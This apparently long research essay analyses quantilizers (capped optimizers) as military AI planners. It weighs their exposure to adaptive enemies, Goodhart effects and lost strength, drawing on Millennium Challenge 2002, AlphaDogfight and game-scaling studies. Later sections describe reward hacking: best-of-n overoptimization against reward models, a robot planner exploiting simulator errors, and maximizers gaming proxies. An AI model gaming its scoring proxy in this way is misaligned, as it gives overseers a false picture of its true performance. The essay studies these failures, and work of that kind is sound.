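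Because nuclear escalation would harm both sides, an enemy that knows which plans to expect has a reason to make them safer. It could, for instance, move its nuclear missiles away from the routes that conventional bombers are likely to take. If it removes the danger from the ten likely plans and leaves a cost of 1 on the other 90, the average cost would be 0.9 for staff and 0 for the quantilizer. Predictability helps in this case, and a state might even want its rival to know the cap.

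This reassurance has limits, because a state can raise the risk of a war it does not want in order to make its rival back down. It might put nuclear weapons close to the most likely routes and announce that it will fire them if attacked. The likely plans then become much more harmful, even though the enemy hopes never to suffer that harm. A government that expects to lose everything may also stop caring about the shared harm.

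The three kinds of harm can occur in the same operation, so a single figure for k obscures the differences between them. Operators could estimate k separately for each kind, then put more trust in the historical figure for harms that the enemy also fears and very little in the figure for harms that it can turn into propaganda.

### Traps made of harmless moves

In the border crisis described earlier, quantilizing each decision separately made a dangerous combination of measures far more likely, though nobody had intended the danger. An enemy can create such combinations on purpose and lure the planner into them.

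Suppose the enemy wants to trap an invading force where the only way out is through a crowded city. The force would get there by taking a small port, then an airfield, then a road junction. Staff would choose each of these moves 10 percent of the time, independently, and each is harmless alone. Together, the three cause 1,000 units of harm that the AI's objective leaves out. Staff would make all three moves in an average of one campaign per 1,000, so the average harm is 1 unit per campaign.

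The enemy now leaves the port, the airfield and the junction lightly guarded, so that each ranks first when its turn comes. A planner that quantilizes each decision separately, with q = 0.1, makes all three moves every time and incurs the full 1,000. An analyst who checked the moves one by one would find that none had ever done harm. The enemy was able to influence the ranking as well as the costs because it knew what the planner's score rewards.

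Poker players call a similar tactic slow play. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a player with a strong hand who bets less than the hand is worth to lure the others into committing more money. This works only if later rounds of betting follow, so a planner that looks only one decision ahead cannot recognize the tactic.

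If the planner could decide at the outset how to respond to everything the enemy might do, quantilizing the whole campaign at once would limit the average harm from the trap to 10. In practice, commanders plan again when the enemy does something the original plan did not cover. Each new draw from the top tenth can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten again. After two such interruptions, the planner has drawn three times, and the factor may be as high as 1,000. An enemy that keeps surprising the planner can therefore weaken the guarantee without setting any particular trap.

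Harmful combinations can also arise among planners that aren't trying to harm one another. In one of Manheim's models, several agents each increase their own quantity, and everyone benefits until the total passes a threshold, after which everyone is worse off. No agent can see what the others are doing. Suppose four allied commands each send two patrols a week across a disputed line, and the enemy will tolerate a weekly total of 10. Each command then adopts a capped planner, which sends three. Each has increased its patrols by only half, but the total has risen from 8 to 12, which is more than the enemy will tolerate.

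Manheim cites a case in which two Amazon pricing programs, each using a simple formula, drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Neither program needed to search hard to cause this, so limiting how hard each one searched would not have prevented it.

### Adversarial Goodhart

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* divides the law into four forms and presents quantilization as a partial remedy for *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimizing hard for a measure leads to unusual options where it no longer fits the goal. When an enemy makes the planner's favourite plans turn out worse, the problem is *adversarial Goodhart*, in which other agents deliberately manipulate the measure.

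*Embedded Agency* warns that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before they manipulate anything. The paper is mostly about adversaries that arise inside an AI system, but the warning applies equally to a foreign army. An enemy that has found a damaging response to the ten likely plans would hide it during exercises and minor incidents and save it for a war. Years of trials might therefore suggest that k = 1 even if that would not hold in a war.

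The enemy can also tamper with the evidence directly. Manheim's list of failures includes *input spoofing*, where an opponent feeds false evidence to a learning system, and *input filtering*, where it hides true evidence. A state could let foreign aircraft cross its territory for years without protest. Overflights would then look low-risk in the data, officers would get used to them, and plans that rely on them would become more common in the base distribution.

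Manheim notes that Enron legally manipulated electricity markets by timing maintenance at its power plants to move prices in its own favour. In his analysis, this was possible because some grids set prices and output with an optimization program that works by known rules, and a plant owner can plan around them. A quantilizer with a published doctrine and a fixed q also optimizes by a known method. Manheim expects simple agents to be exploited by agents that model their opponents more accurately.

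He doubts that limits on optimization would help. Satisficing methods, in which he includes quantilizers, can stop an agent from exploiting others or from optimizing too hard by accident, but he thinks they are not an effective defence against agents that set out to exploit them or against failures that arise from interaction.

Manheim states this view in a sentence, without proof or experiment. The cases of the new measure with a cost of 50 and the allied patrols both support him. But his view is too strong when the enemy can only move a fixed amount of harm around, because such an enemy can inflict a cost of 100 on the predictable maximizer but only 10 on the quantilizer.

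The same is true of false intelligence. In another of Manheim's models, the victim sees only a noisy measurement of what it wants, and the opponent steers it towards the noisiest cases, where a high reading is least reliable. If an enemy makes one disastrous doctrinal plan look excellent, a maximizer will pick it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick it one time in ten. To control the quantilizer's choice completely, the enemy would have to do the same for plans that together make up a tenth of what staff would choose.

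### Millennium Challenge 2002

No army has reported using a quantilizer against an adaptive enemy. The closest historical evidence comes from a war game in which one commander planned against the other side's known methods.

U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002 in July and August of that year and described it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. The exercise involved more than 13,500 people, combined live troops with computer-simulated forces, and assessed a concept called rapid decisive operations. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), a Blue team of 350 people played the U.S. military of 2007. A Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played an enemy that most people took for Iraq or Iran.

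Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper knew that the United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emption, so he decided to strike first. When the carrier group came within range, Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives attacked in swarms. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences. Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the carrier, and says the official final report found that Red surprised Blue largely because Blue kept to well-known and practised tactics.

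Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002; partly declassified and posted by the National Security Archive, 2024), describes how he used that knowledge. Red knew that Blue could intercept electronic communications, so it sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used flashing lights to direct aircraft on the runway. Blue expected that destroying Red's main communications would make Red switch to cell phones and satellite links that Blue could tap, but Van Riper had planned to avoid this. In effect, Blue had estimated the value of its attack by assuming Red would follow a policy it had already abandoned.

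Red also repeatedly used its chemical weapons as "bait" to draw Blue into unfavourable fights against forces Red had positioned in advance. In another episode, one of Blue's actions indirectly and unintentionally cut civilians off from medical care, and some died. Red exploited the deaths in an information operation that contributed to Blue's decision to redirect its surveillance at a critical moment, which gave Red a military advantage.

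How much of this would carry over to a real war is disputed. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post about the exercise, gives the organizers' reply that the game put the fleet unusually close to shore and kept it from using its defensive systems. They also say an anomaly in the simulation left the naval staff unaware of an attack that their commander knew was coming. If that is right, Red succeeded partly because of how the game was designed.

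Other features of the design favoured Blue. Van Riper complains that Blue's forces fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy could have had by then, and that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed so that the game could go on. They also refused his request to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. From 29 July they increasingly scripted the fighting, which ensured a Blue victory, according to the official report quoted by Zenko. The same report rated the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", according to The Spokesman-Review. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that teachers of wargaming use the exercise as an example of how not to run a war game. Anderson had been on the Red team.

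The game did not test the 1/q bound. Blue's planners were people, so they correspond to the base distribution rather than to a quantilizer, and any sensible formula would count sunken ships. But the game is evidence that a capable opponent will study doctrine and target it, and that the harm ordinary plans did in the past can be a poor guide to the harm they will do, even when people choose the plans. Zenko reports that when Van Riper protested about the restrictions, the head of Joint Forces Command, General Buck Kernan, replied that the enemy "would never have done what you did". A quantilizer that drew on the same doctrine would have left Red with fewer plans to prepare for.

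The exercise would also have been a poor source for estimating k. Van Riper notes that its simulated news media did not include truly independent reporters, and that the models left out Blue and neutral infrastructure. Blue destroyed three commercial radio and television stations and shut two critical journalists out of its briefings. Van Riper expected that both actions would have damaged Blue's standing in the region in reality, but they had little effect in the game.

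After the controllers refloated the fleet, Blue's commander applied the lessons of the first attack and his forces held off the later ones, although the growing restrictions on Red make it hard to know how much he contributed. Human staff could change their habits within days, but a quantilizer tied to written doctrine would have kept choosing from the old plans until someone rewrote the doctrine.

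## How much strength the cap gives up

A capped planner gives up some strength in every operation, even against an enemy that never studies it. People who argue against capping assume that this loss is large and leads to defeat. The loss depends mostly on how much better the best plans are than merely good ones.

### The loss in plan quality

Suppose a single number measures each plan's quality and the planner's score ranks plans correctly. Suppose also that the uncapped side searches by drawing many plans from the same base distribution and keeping the best.

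In the earlier example, where 100 plans score from 1 to 100 points, the ten best average 95.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore scores 4.5 points below the best plan on average, and further search among the 100 plans cannot widen that gap.

Where quality has no such ceiling, the result depends on how quickly excellent plans become rare. This happens very fast if quality follows a normal distribution, but slowly if quality has a heavy tail, as in a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the share of plans with quality above *x* is 1/x², so one plan in 100 has quality above 10 and one in 10,000 has quality above 100.

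| How the side chooses | Average quality if normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Average quality if Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0 | 2 |
| q = 0.1 | 1.76 | 6.3 |
| q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 20 |
| q = 0.001 | 3.37 | 63 |
| Best of a thousand draws | 3.24 | 56 |
| Best of a million draws | 4.9 | 1,770 |
| Best of a billion draws | 6.1 | 56,000 |

How much strength the cap gives up depends heavily on how quality is distributed. Setting q = 0.001 keeps more than two-thirds of the improvement over imitation that the best of a million draws offers when quality is normally distributed, but less than 4 percent with the Pareto distribution.

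Both shapes probably occur in war. Distance, fuel and road capacity limit supply plans, so their quality should have a ceiling or a thin tail. Surprise attacks are more likely to have a heavy tail, since most achieve little and a few, like Red's opening strike in Millennium Challenge 2002, cripple a fleet. Even for surprise attacks, the Pareto column must stop applying at some point, because no plan can destroy more than the enemy has. A staff could estimate the shape by scoring a few thousand of its own plans, but the sample would contain almost none of the plans that turn up once in a million draws.

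### Keeping up with a harder search

A quantilizer with a fixed q falls further behind as its opponent searches more. Under the normal distribution, the gap grows slowly. The opponent's best plan improves by about 1.6 standard deviations when its search goes from a thousand draws to a million, and by only another 1.2 when it goes from a million to a billion. Under the Pareto distribution, the best plan becomes about 32 times as good with each thousandfold increase in draws.

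To keep up, the capped side has to lower q as fast as the opponent increases its number of draws. Matching the best of a million draws takes a q of about one in 650,000 if quality is normally distributed and one in 785,000 if it is Pareto. The 1/q bound then allows an expected unspecified cost about 650,000 to 785,000 times the staff's, which is too loose to give much protection. The bound is tighter against a smaller search. The vendors' programs in the Air Force experiment produced about 300 solutions per problem. A q of 0.005 would match the best of 300 draws from a normal distribution and limit the expected cost to 200 times the staff's.

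Information theory gives another way to count this. A message of *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ plans, and a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that may output only log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.1 that is 3.3 bits, and for q of one in a million it is about 20. The argument runs in both directions:

- **The quantilizer can match the limited maximizer.** Let the base distribution produce n-bit messages by tossing coins, so that each has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Plans at least as good as the best message then make up at least 1/2ⁿ of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ picks only from those.
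- **The limited maximizer can match the quantilizer.** Draw a long numbered list of plans from the base distribution, using a pseudo-random generator so that a short program can reproduce it. About one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, so one almost certainly appears within the first several times 2ⁿ entries. Its number takes n bits plus a few more, and the maximizer can output that number.

The "few more" bits matter at the values of q that operators would consider. Three extra bits change q by a factor of eight, so the equivalence is loose at q = 0.1 and much tighter at q of one in a million. The equivalence also requires a language in which a short message can describe a program.

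Quantilization and a limit on output are equivalent in score, but that doesn't show they are equally safe. A maximizer that always uses the same list always picks the same plan, which may be one that officers would choose once in a million times. A quantilizer's chance of picking that plan is limited by how often the officers would choose it.

If the maximizer draws a fresh list of plans each time, its chance of choosing any given plan a is at most the number of draws times p(a), because it can choose only plans on the list. For an enemy that takes the best of a million human-like plans, that limit is a million times p(a). A quantilizer that matches its strength has about the same limit, so the two sides run similar risks.

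### Plans that doctrine never contains

Lowering q never lets the capped side choose plan 101, because that plan is missing from doctrine. If plan 101 scores 150 and the best doctrinal plan scores 100, the capped side is at least 50 points behind.

A plan that officers would very rarely choose is almost as far out of reach. To use a one-in-a-million plan in half of all operations, the planner would need q = 0.000002, and the bound would be a factor of 500,000. Widening the base distribution would help, but it would mean trusting plans with less of a human track record.

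How much strength the cap gives up depends on how complete doctrine is. Armies have had a long time to find good ways of crossing a river, so software may have little to add. For a new weapon, such as a swarm of several thousand drones, the doctrinal list may be short and lack most of the good plans. An uncapped side would therefore gain most in the first years after a new weapon appears, before officers on the other side copy what works and it becomes doctrine.

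### From plan quality to the chance of winning

A shortfall in quality matters only as far as it changes who wins. A *contest function* turns the two sides' strengths into a probability of winning, and a common one uses the ratio of the strengths. If S is our strength and E the enemy's:

chance of winning = Sᵐ / (Sᵐ + Eᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive a difference in strength is. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever their strengths, and at a very high *m*, the stronger side almost always wins.

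Suppose the two sides have equal forces, strength depends only on the plan, and doctrinal plans have an average strength of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. An enemy that uses the best of a million draws then has a strength of about 149. A quantilizer averages 118 at q = 0.1, 127 at q = 0.01 and 134 at q = 0.001, or roughly 80, 85 and 90 percent of the enemy's strength.

| Strength relative to the enemy | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
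|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (about q = 0.001) | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| 85% (about q = 0.01) | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| 80% (about q = 0.1) | 44% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |

The same cap can be a minor handicap or make defeat very likely, depending on m. If m is 1, a government might well accept a 44 percent chance of winning in return for a planner that is much less likely to cause a catastrophe, but few would accept a 10 percent chance.

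A long war raises the effective exponent. If a side has a 44 percent chance of winning each battle, and the battles are independent, it has about a 35 percent chance of winning most of 11 battles, the same as in a single contest with an exponent of 2.7. Battles are not independent, since the loser of one usually enters the next with fewer forces, and this should favour the stronger side even more.

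With the Pareto distribution, the exponent m hardly matters. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average strength is 6.3, compared with 1,770 for the adversary, and its chance of winning is below 1 percent even at m = 1.

At the other extreme, if the better plan always wins, only the ranking of the two plans matters, so the shape of the distribution makes no difference. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a toy model of this kind, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time.

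A quantilizer fits easily into the same model. Its plan is equally likely to fall anywhere in the top fraction q, and it wins if all *n* of the opponent's draws rank lower. Averaging over the positions its plan may have gives:

chance of winning = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹) / (q × (n + 1))

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer wins 62 percent of the time against the best of ten draws, 10 percent against the best of 100, and 1 percent against the best of 1,000. Each side wins about half the time when q is about 1.6 divided by the number of draws. A thin tail therefore helps the capped side only if the side with a slightly better plan often fails to win.

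### When numbers compensate

The sides need not have equal forces. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that show how far numbers can make up for lower effectiveness. Suppose A units fight B units, and every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing:

rate of loss of A = b × B

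rate of loss of B = a × A

Here *a* and *b* are the effectiveness of one unit on each side. As the fight goes on, a × A² and b × B² fall at the same rate, 2 × a × b × A × B, so the difference between them stays constant. The side with the larger quantity still has units left when the other has none. Fighting strength is therefore proportional to effectiveness times the square of numbers, which is Lanchester's square law.

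A side whose units are half as effective as the enemy's therefore needs only 1.41 times as many (the square root of 2) to be even. At 80 percent of the enemy's effectiveness, it needs 12 percent more units, so a state with a somewhat larger force can make up for a cap that lowers effectiveness by 20 percent.

Extra numbers can bring victory, but with heavy losses. Suppose 150 units at half effectiveness meet 100 enemy units. They destroy all 100 but lose 100 of their own, leaving 50. If each side starts with 100 units, the less effective side loses everything and the enemy keeps 71.

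The square law also assumes that the larger force fights all at once, which depends partly on planning. Suppose the side with half the effectiveness brings 141 units, enough for a draw, but the enemy, by planning well, catches them in two equal groups, one after the other. The enemy destroys both groups and still has 71 of its 100 units. Poor planning can therefore cancel an advantage in numbers. Where units fight one at a time, the advantage of numbers is no longer squared, so a side with half the effectiveness needs twice the units for a draw.

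### What more computing power buys in games

Researchers can directly measure how much stronger a board game program gets when it searches or trains more. They usually express strength as an Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Once a program had enough training to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until it played perfectly. Jones also found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during play.

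Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, two games about lining up pieces, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). They show that when each doubling of compute adds the same amount of Elo, the chance of winning follows the ratio contest function, with compute in place of strength. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, compared with about 1.3 in Jones's data, and they do not know why the figures differ. Their *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that larger networks became worse in some games, apparently because they concentrated on common positions near the end of the game and neglected more important early ones.

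More recent work on search during play mostly shows diminishing returns. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated 1,658 when it played its network's preferred move without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to copy the main one rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches, below the main network's rating with a tenth as many. Better judgement therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in search.

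War is more like a game with hidden information than like ordinary chess. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports matches of 10,000 games between versions of the program Obscuro, in which one version had twice as much time as the other. The version with more time scored 56.4 percent at the fastest speeds but only 52.3 percent at the slowest.

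The table shows these results as gains per doubling. The Hex and chess figures are converted from the gain for a tenfold increase, assuming each doubling adds the same amount.

| Game | What one side has twice as much of | That side's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | Training compute | about 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | Training compute | 59% |
| Chess, between 10,000 and 100,000 searches | Searches per move | 56% |
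| Fog of War chess, 1/8 against 1/16 of a second | Thinking time | 56% |
| Fog of War chess, 4 seconds against 2 | Thinking time | 52% |

More search does not always bring diminishing returns. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a heuristic Hex player with a version that also searches, on a 13×13 board. The searching version won 57 percent of games with 100 simulations per move, 81 percent with 800 and 97 percent with 1,600. These are averages of five runs, which varied widely at the low end.

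These programs differ from a quantilizer because even those with less compute played the best move they found, whereas a quantilizer may have plenty of compute and not use its best result. We can compare them roughly by counting one draw in Jones's toy model as one unit of compute. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then matches a searcher that makes 16 draws, so an opponent that makes a million draws has about 62,500 times as much compute as that searcher. With the Connect Four exponent, the quantilizer would win about one game in 430. With the exponent implied by the slowest Fog of War games, about 0.13, it would win nearly one in five. The second figure extrapolates from a single doubling of compute to about 16 doublings, so it shows only how sensitive the answer is to the game.

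### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

The closest military test of a machine without human habits took place in August 2020. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the US military, had eight teams build AI agents to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. The winner, Heron Systems' agent Falco, then won all five duels against an experienced F-16 instructor. The organizers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), attributes Falco's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

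Human pilots train under rules against such attacks. They may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from angles above 135 degrees, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision with its opponents. In this report's terms, it was choosing a plan outside the base distribution, or at its far edge. Banger told reporters that the training rules build habits, and that an AI could exploit a pilot's discomfort with close passes and frontal shots.

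But the simulation did not enforce the rules on either side, and DARPA's programme manager said both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger was therefore free to copy Falco's tactics, and any handicap he had came from habit. Unlike Falco, he could also adapt between fights, and he lasted longer in the fifth by manoeuvring differently.

Falco's speed and aim explain much of the result, even if Falco and Banger planned equally well. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft at every moment, which DeMay and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. It did not have to decide when to fire, because any target inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long took damage automatically. This rewarded holding the nose steady to within a fraction of a degree, and commentators described Falco's aim as superhuman. Banger saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset, although he was spared the physical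 strain of hard turns.

Falco's earlier win over Lockheed Martin's agent, by 16 kills to 4, is useful evidence because neither machine had a pilot's training habits. Falco's lead developer told Aviation Week that in many of those fights both aircraft pointed at each other and did damage, and Falco gained its lead in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim slipped. A planner for a whole campaign gets little benefit from a split-second advantage in aim.

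DARPA then moved its agents from the simulator to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16, and made them follow rules. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the 2020 agents had not yet learned to respect safety guidelines, combat training rules or the jet's structural limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* confirms that engineers added the structural limits before live flights began. The agents' original objective had not included avoiding damage to the airframe, and turning too hard had no consequences in the simulator.

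In September 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft passed nose-to-nose as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off. DARPA says the agents broke no training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

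An agent can thus obey human limits and still fight, but the flights don't show how much strength it loses by obeying them. Officials kept the number of wins secret, and the programme manager told Breaking Defense (2024) that who won was not the best way to understand the tests. Measuring the loss properly would require testing the same agent against the same opponents with and without the rules, and officials have described no such trial. The rules also differ from a quantilizer's cap, because they forbid dangers that engineers can name, such as flying too close, but let the agent optimize as hard as it can within those limits.

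*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the X-62A flights used no real-world sensors and faced no uncooperative adversary. The Air Force has since addressed the lack of sensors. In tests in April 2026, agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), and engineers tried out stronger safety rules that keep agents within user-set limits.

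In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The next phase will involve several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, where precise gun aim should matter much less than choosing where to fly and when to fire. A contest between rule-bound and unrestricted agents at that range would therefore be better evidence about planning than the 2020 duels.

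## Whether optimizing harder wins

Hex and chess programs search with the exact rules of the game they will play, but a campaign planner has only a simulator and a scoring formula, and both contain errors. The case against the cap depends on the uncapped side actually being stronger, but a harder search guarantees only that it is stronger by its own estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose every plan a staff could propose is worth 50 points, and a war game scores each plan either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. If the staff scores one plan, the average score is 50. If it scores two plans and keeps the higher, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is overrated, so the winning score averages 55. With five plans, the winning score averages 59.4, although the chosen plan is still worth 50.

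This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable. The plan with the highest estimated value is therefore the one most likely to be overestimated, and the expected error grows with the number of plans searched.

Real plans differ in quality, so a wider search also finds better ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of the apparent gain is real. If quality and errors are independent, both follow normal distributions, and the errors average zero, then:

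expected true value = average value + (score − average value) × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose again that doctrinal plans have an average strength of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the war game's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is then one half, so half of any apparent gain is error.

| How the side chooses | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true strength | Overestimate |
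|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 125 | 112 | 12 |
| Best of 100 plans | 135 | 118 | 18 |
| Best of 1,000 plans | 146 | 123 | 23 |
| Best of a million plans | 169 | 134 | 34 |

The curse alone does not make the side that searches harder lose. That side compares a million plans and overestimates the one it chooses by 34 points, but its plan is still 22 points stronger than the quantilizer's. Without scoring errors, the gap would have been 31 points. In the ratio contest function with an exponent of 5, the errors raise the quantilizer's chance of winning from about 24 percent to 29 percent.

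Overestimates can also lead a government to start a war it would probably lose. If it believes its plan has a strength of 169 when the true strength is 134, it may attack an enemy with a strength of 150.

### Errors that more search makes worse

Gao and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. More search can lower the expected true value only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as a few plans with enormous errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a simulator bug, such as trucks that never run out of fuel, and the simulator scores all other plans correctly. The plan that exploits the bug gets the highest score, but its true strength is 50.

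| How the side chooses | Chance of choosing a plan that exploits the bug | Average true strength |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 1% | 117 |
| Best of 10 plans | 1% | 115 |
| Best of 100 plans | 10% | 118 |
| Best of 1,000 plans | 63% | 80 |
| Best of 10,000 plans | nearly 100% | 50 |

Here the quantilizer is much stronger than an opponent that searches 1,000 plans or more, though an opponent that knew to stop at 100 would do slightly better.

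Language models show the same rise and fall. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its predictions as scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. To measure true quality cheaply, Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and selected answers with those. As n increased, the gold score of the selected answers rose at first and then fell. They fitted this formula to the results:

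gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers depart from what the language model would ordinarily write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Reaching that point can take a very large search, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. According to the formula, a gain that peaked at 100 answers would disappear at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

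Noisy data can make the peak come much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that study, best-of-n sampling got worse once n exceeded 16.

Robot experiments come closer to military planning because the software tests possible actions in a simulator before acting. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored them for progress and safety. The researchers put errors into the scoring simulator only. In one condition its object positions were off by about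 10 centimetres, and in two others its arm responded too strongly or too weakly.

More search still helped on average over 60 tasks, each run ten times per condition. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 percent with a perfect simulator, and to 47.0 percent with the faulty ones. The errors did more damage to safety. The share of runs that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3 to 4.5 percent with the perfect simulator, but only to 9.1 percent with the faulty ones.

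In some tasks, more search made the results worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50 percent with five candidates to 10 percent with 75. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and Khattar and colleagues picked out that task because it showed the effect strongly.

They also tested a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The rule still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. The larger search had found more movements whose danger the simulator missed, and no filter that relies on the same simulator can remove those. A military planner that uses its own war game to screen plans for escalation would have the same problem.

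### Carey's experiments

The experiments above compare maximizers that search more with maximizers that search less. Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In each, he gave the software recordings of people doing the task and a proxy, a score that only roughly matched the true goal. He then compared a program that maximized the proxy, a program that imitated all the recordings, and quantilizers that imitated only the recordings with the highest proxy scores.

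| Task and true goal | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot: stay up and move forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, but little better at larger q |
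| Video Pinball: score well without trapping the ball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

In all three tasks, the maximizer scored high on the proxy and low on the true goal, and the quantilizers beat it. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The paper's abstract is more favourable and states that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". Carey's theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task whose hidden reward could never be positive, but the quantilizers did not do especially well there.

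Small samples may explain part of this. Setting q = 0.01 leaves about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper recordings to imitate, but only nine of the 901 from Mountain Car and four of the 380 from Video Pinball. Carey notes that his programs only approximate true quantilizers, because they learn from a sample of human behaviour. A military staff has few recorded campaigns, so it would face the same shortage at a small q.

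The results support the claim that a maximizer with a bad objective can lose to a capped planner. But Carey chose bad objectives on purpose, and a combat simulator should predict victory better than forward lean predicts hopping. His tasks also had no opponents.

### How the cap limits scoring errors

The 1/q bound also applies to errors in the score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, looked for a version of best-of-n that does not get worse as n grows. They added a penalty for making any answer more than *M* times as likely as the language model ordinarily would. The best rule under this penalty picks at random from the top 1/*M* of the model's ordinary answers, ranked by the score, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/*M*.

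They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the selected answer is truly better than a random ordinary one. Let ε be the fraction of random pairs of ordinary answers that the score ranks in the wrong order. A quantilizer picks no answer more than 1/q times as often as the language model would, so its true and estimated win rates differ by at most ε/q. For best-of-n, the limit is n × ε.

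Suppose a war game misjudges 1 percent of pairs of ordinary plans. By the war game's estimate, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would win 95 percent of comparisons with ordinary plans. Misjudgments can lower that by at most 10 percentage points, so its true win rate is at least 85 percent. The highest-rated of 1,000 plans would win 99.9 percent by the same estimate, but the bound on the error is then 1,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing about the true win rate.

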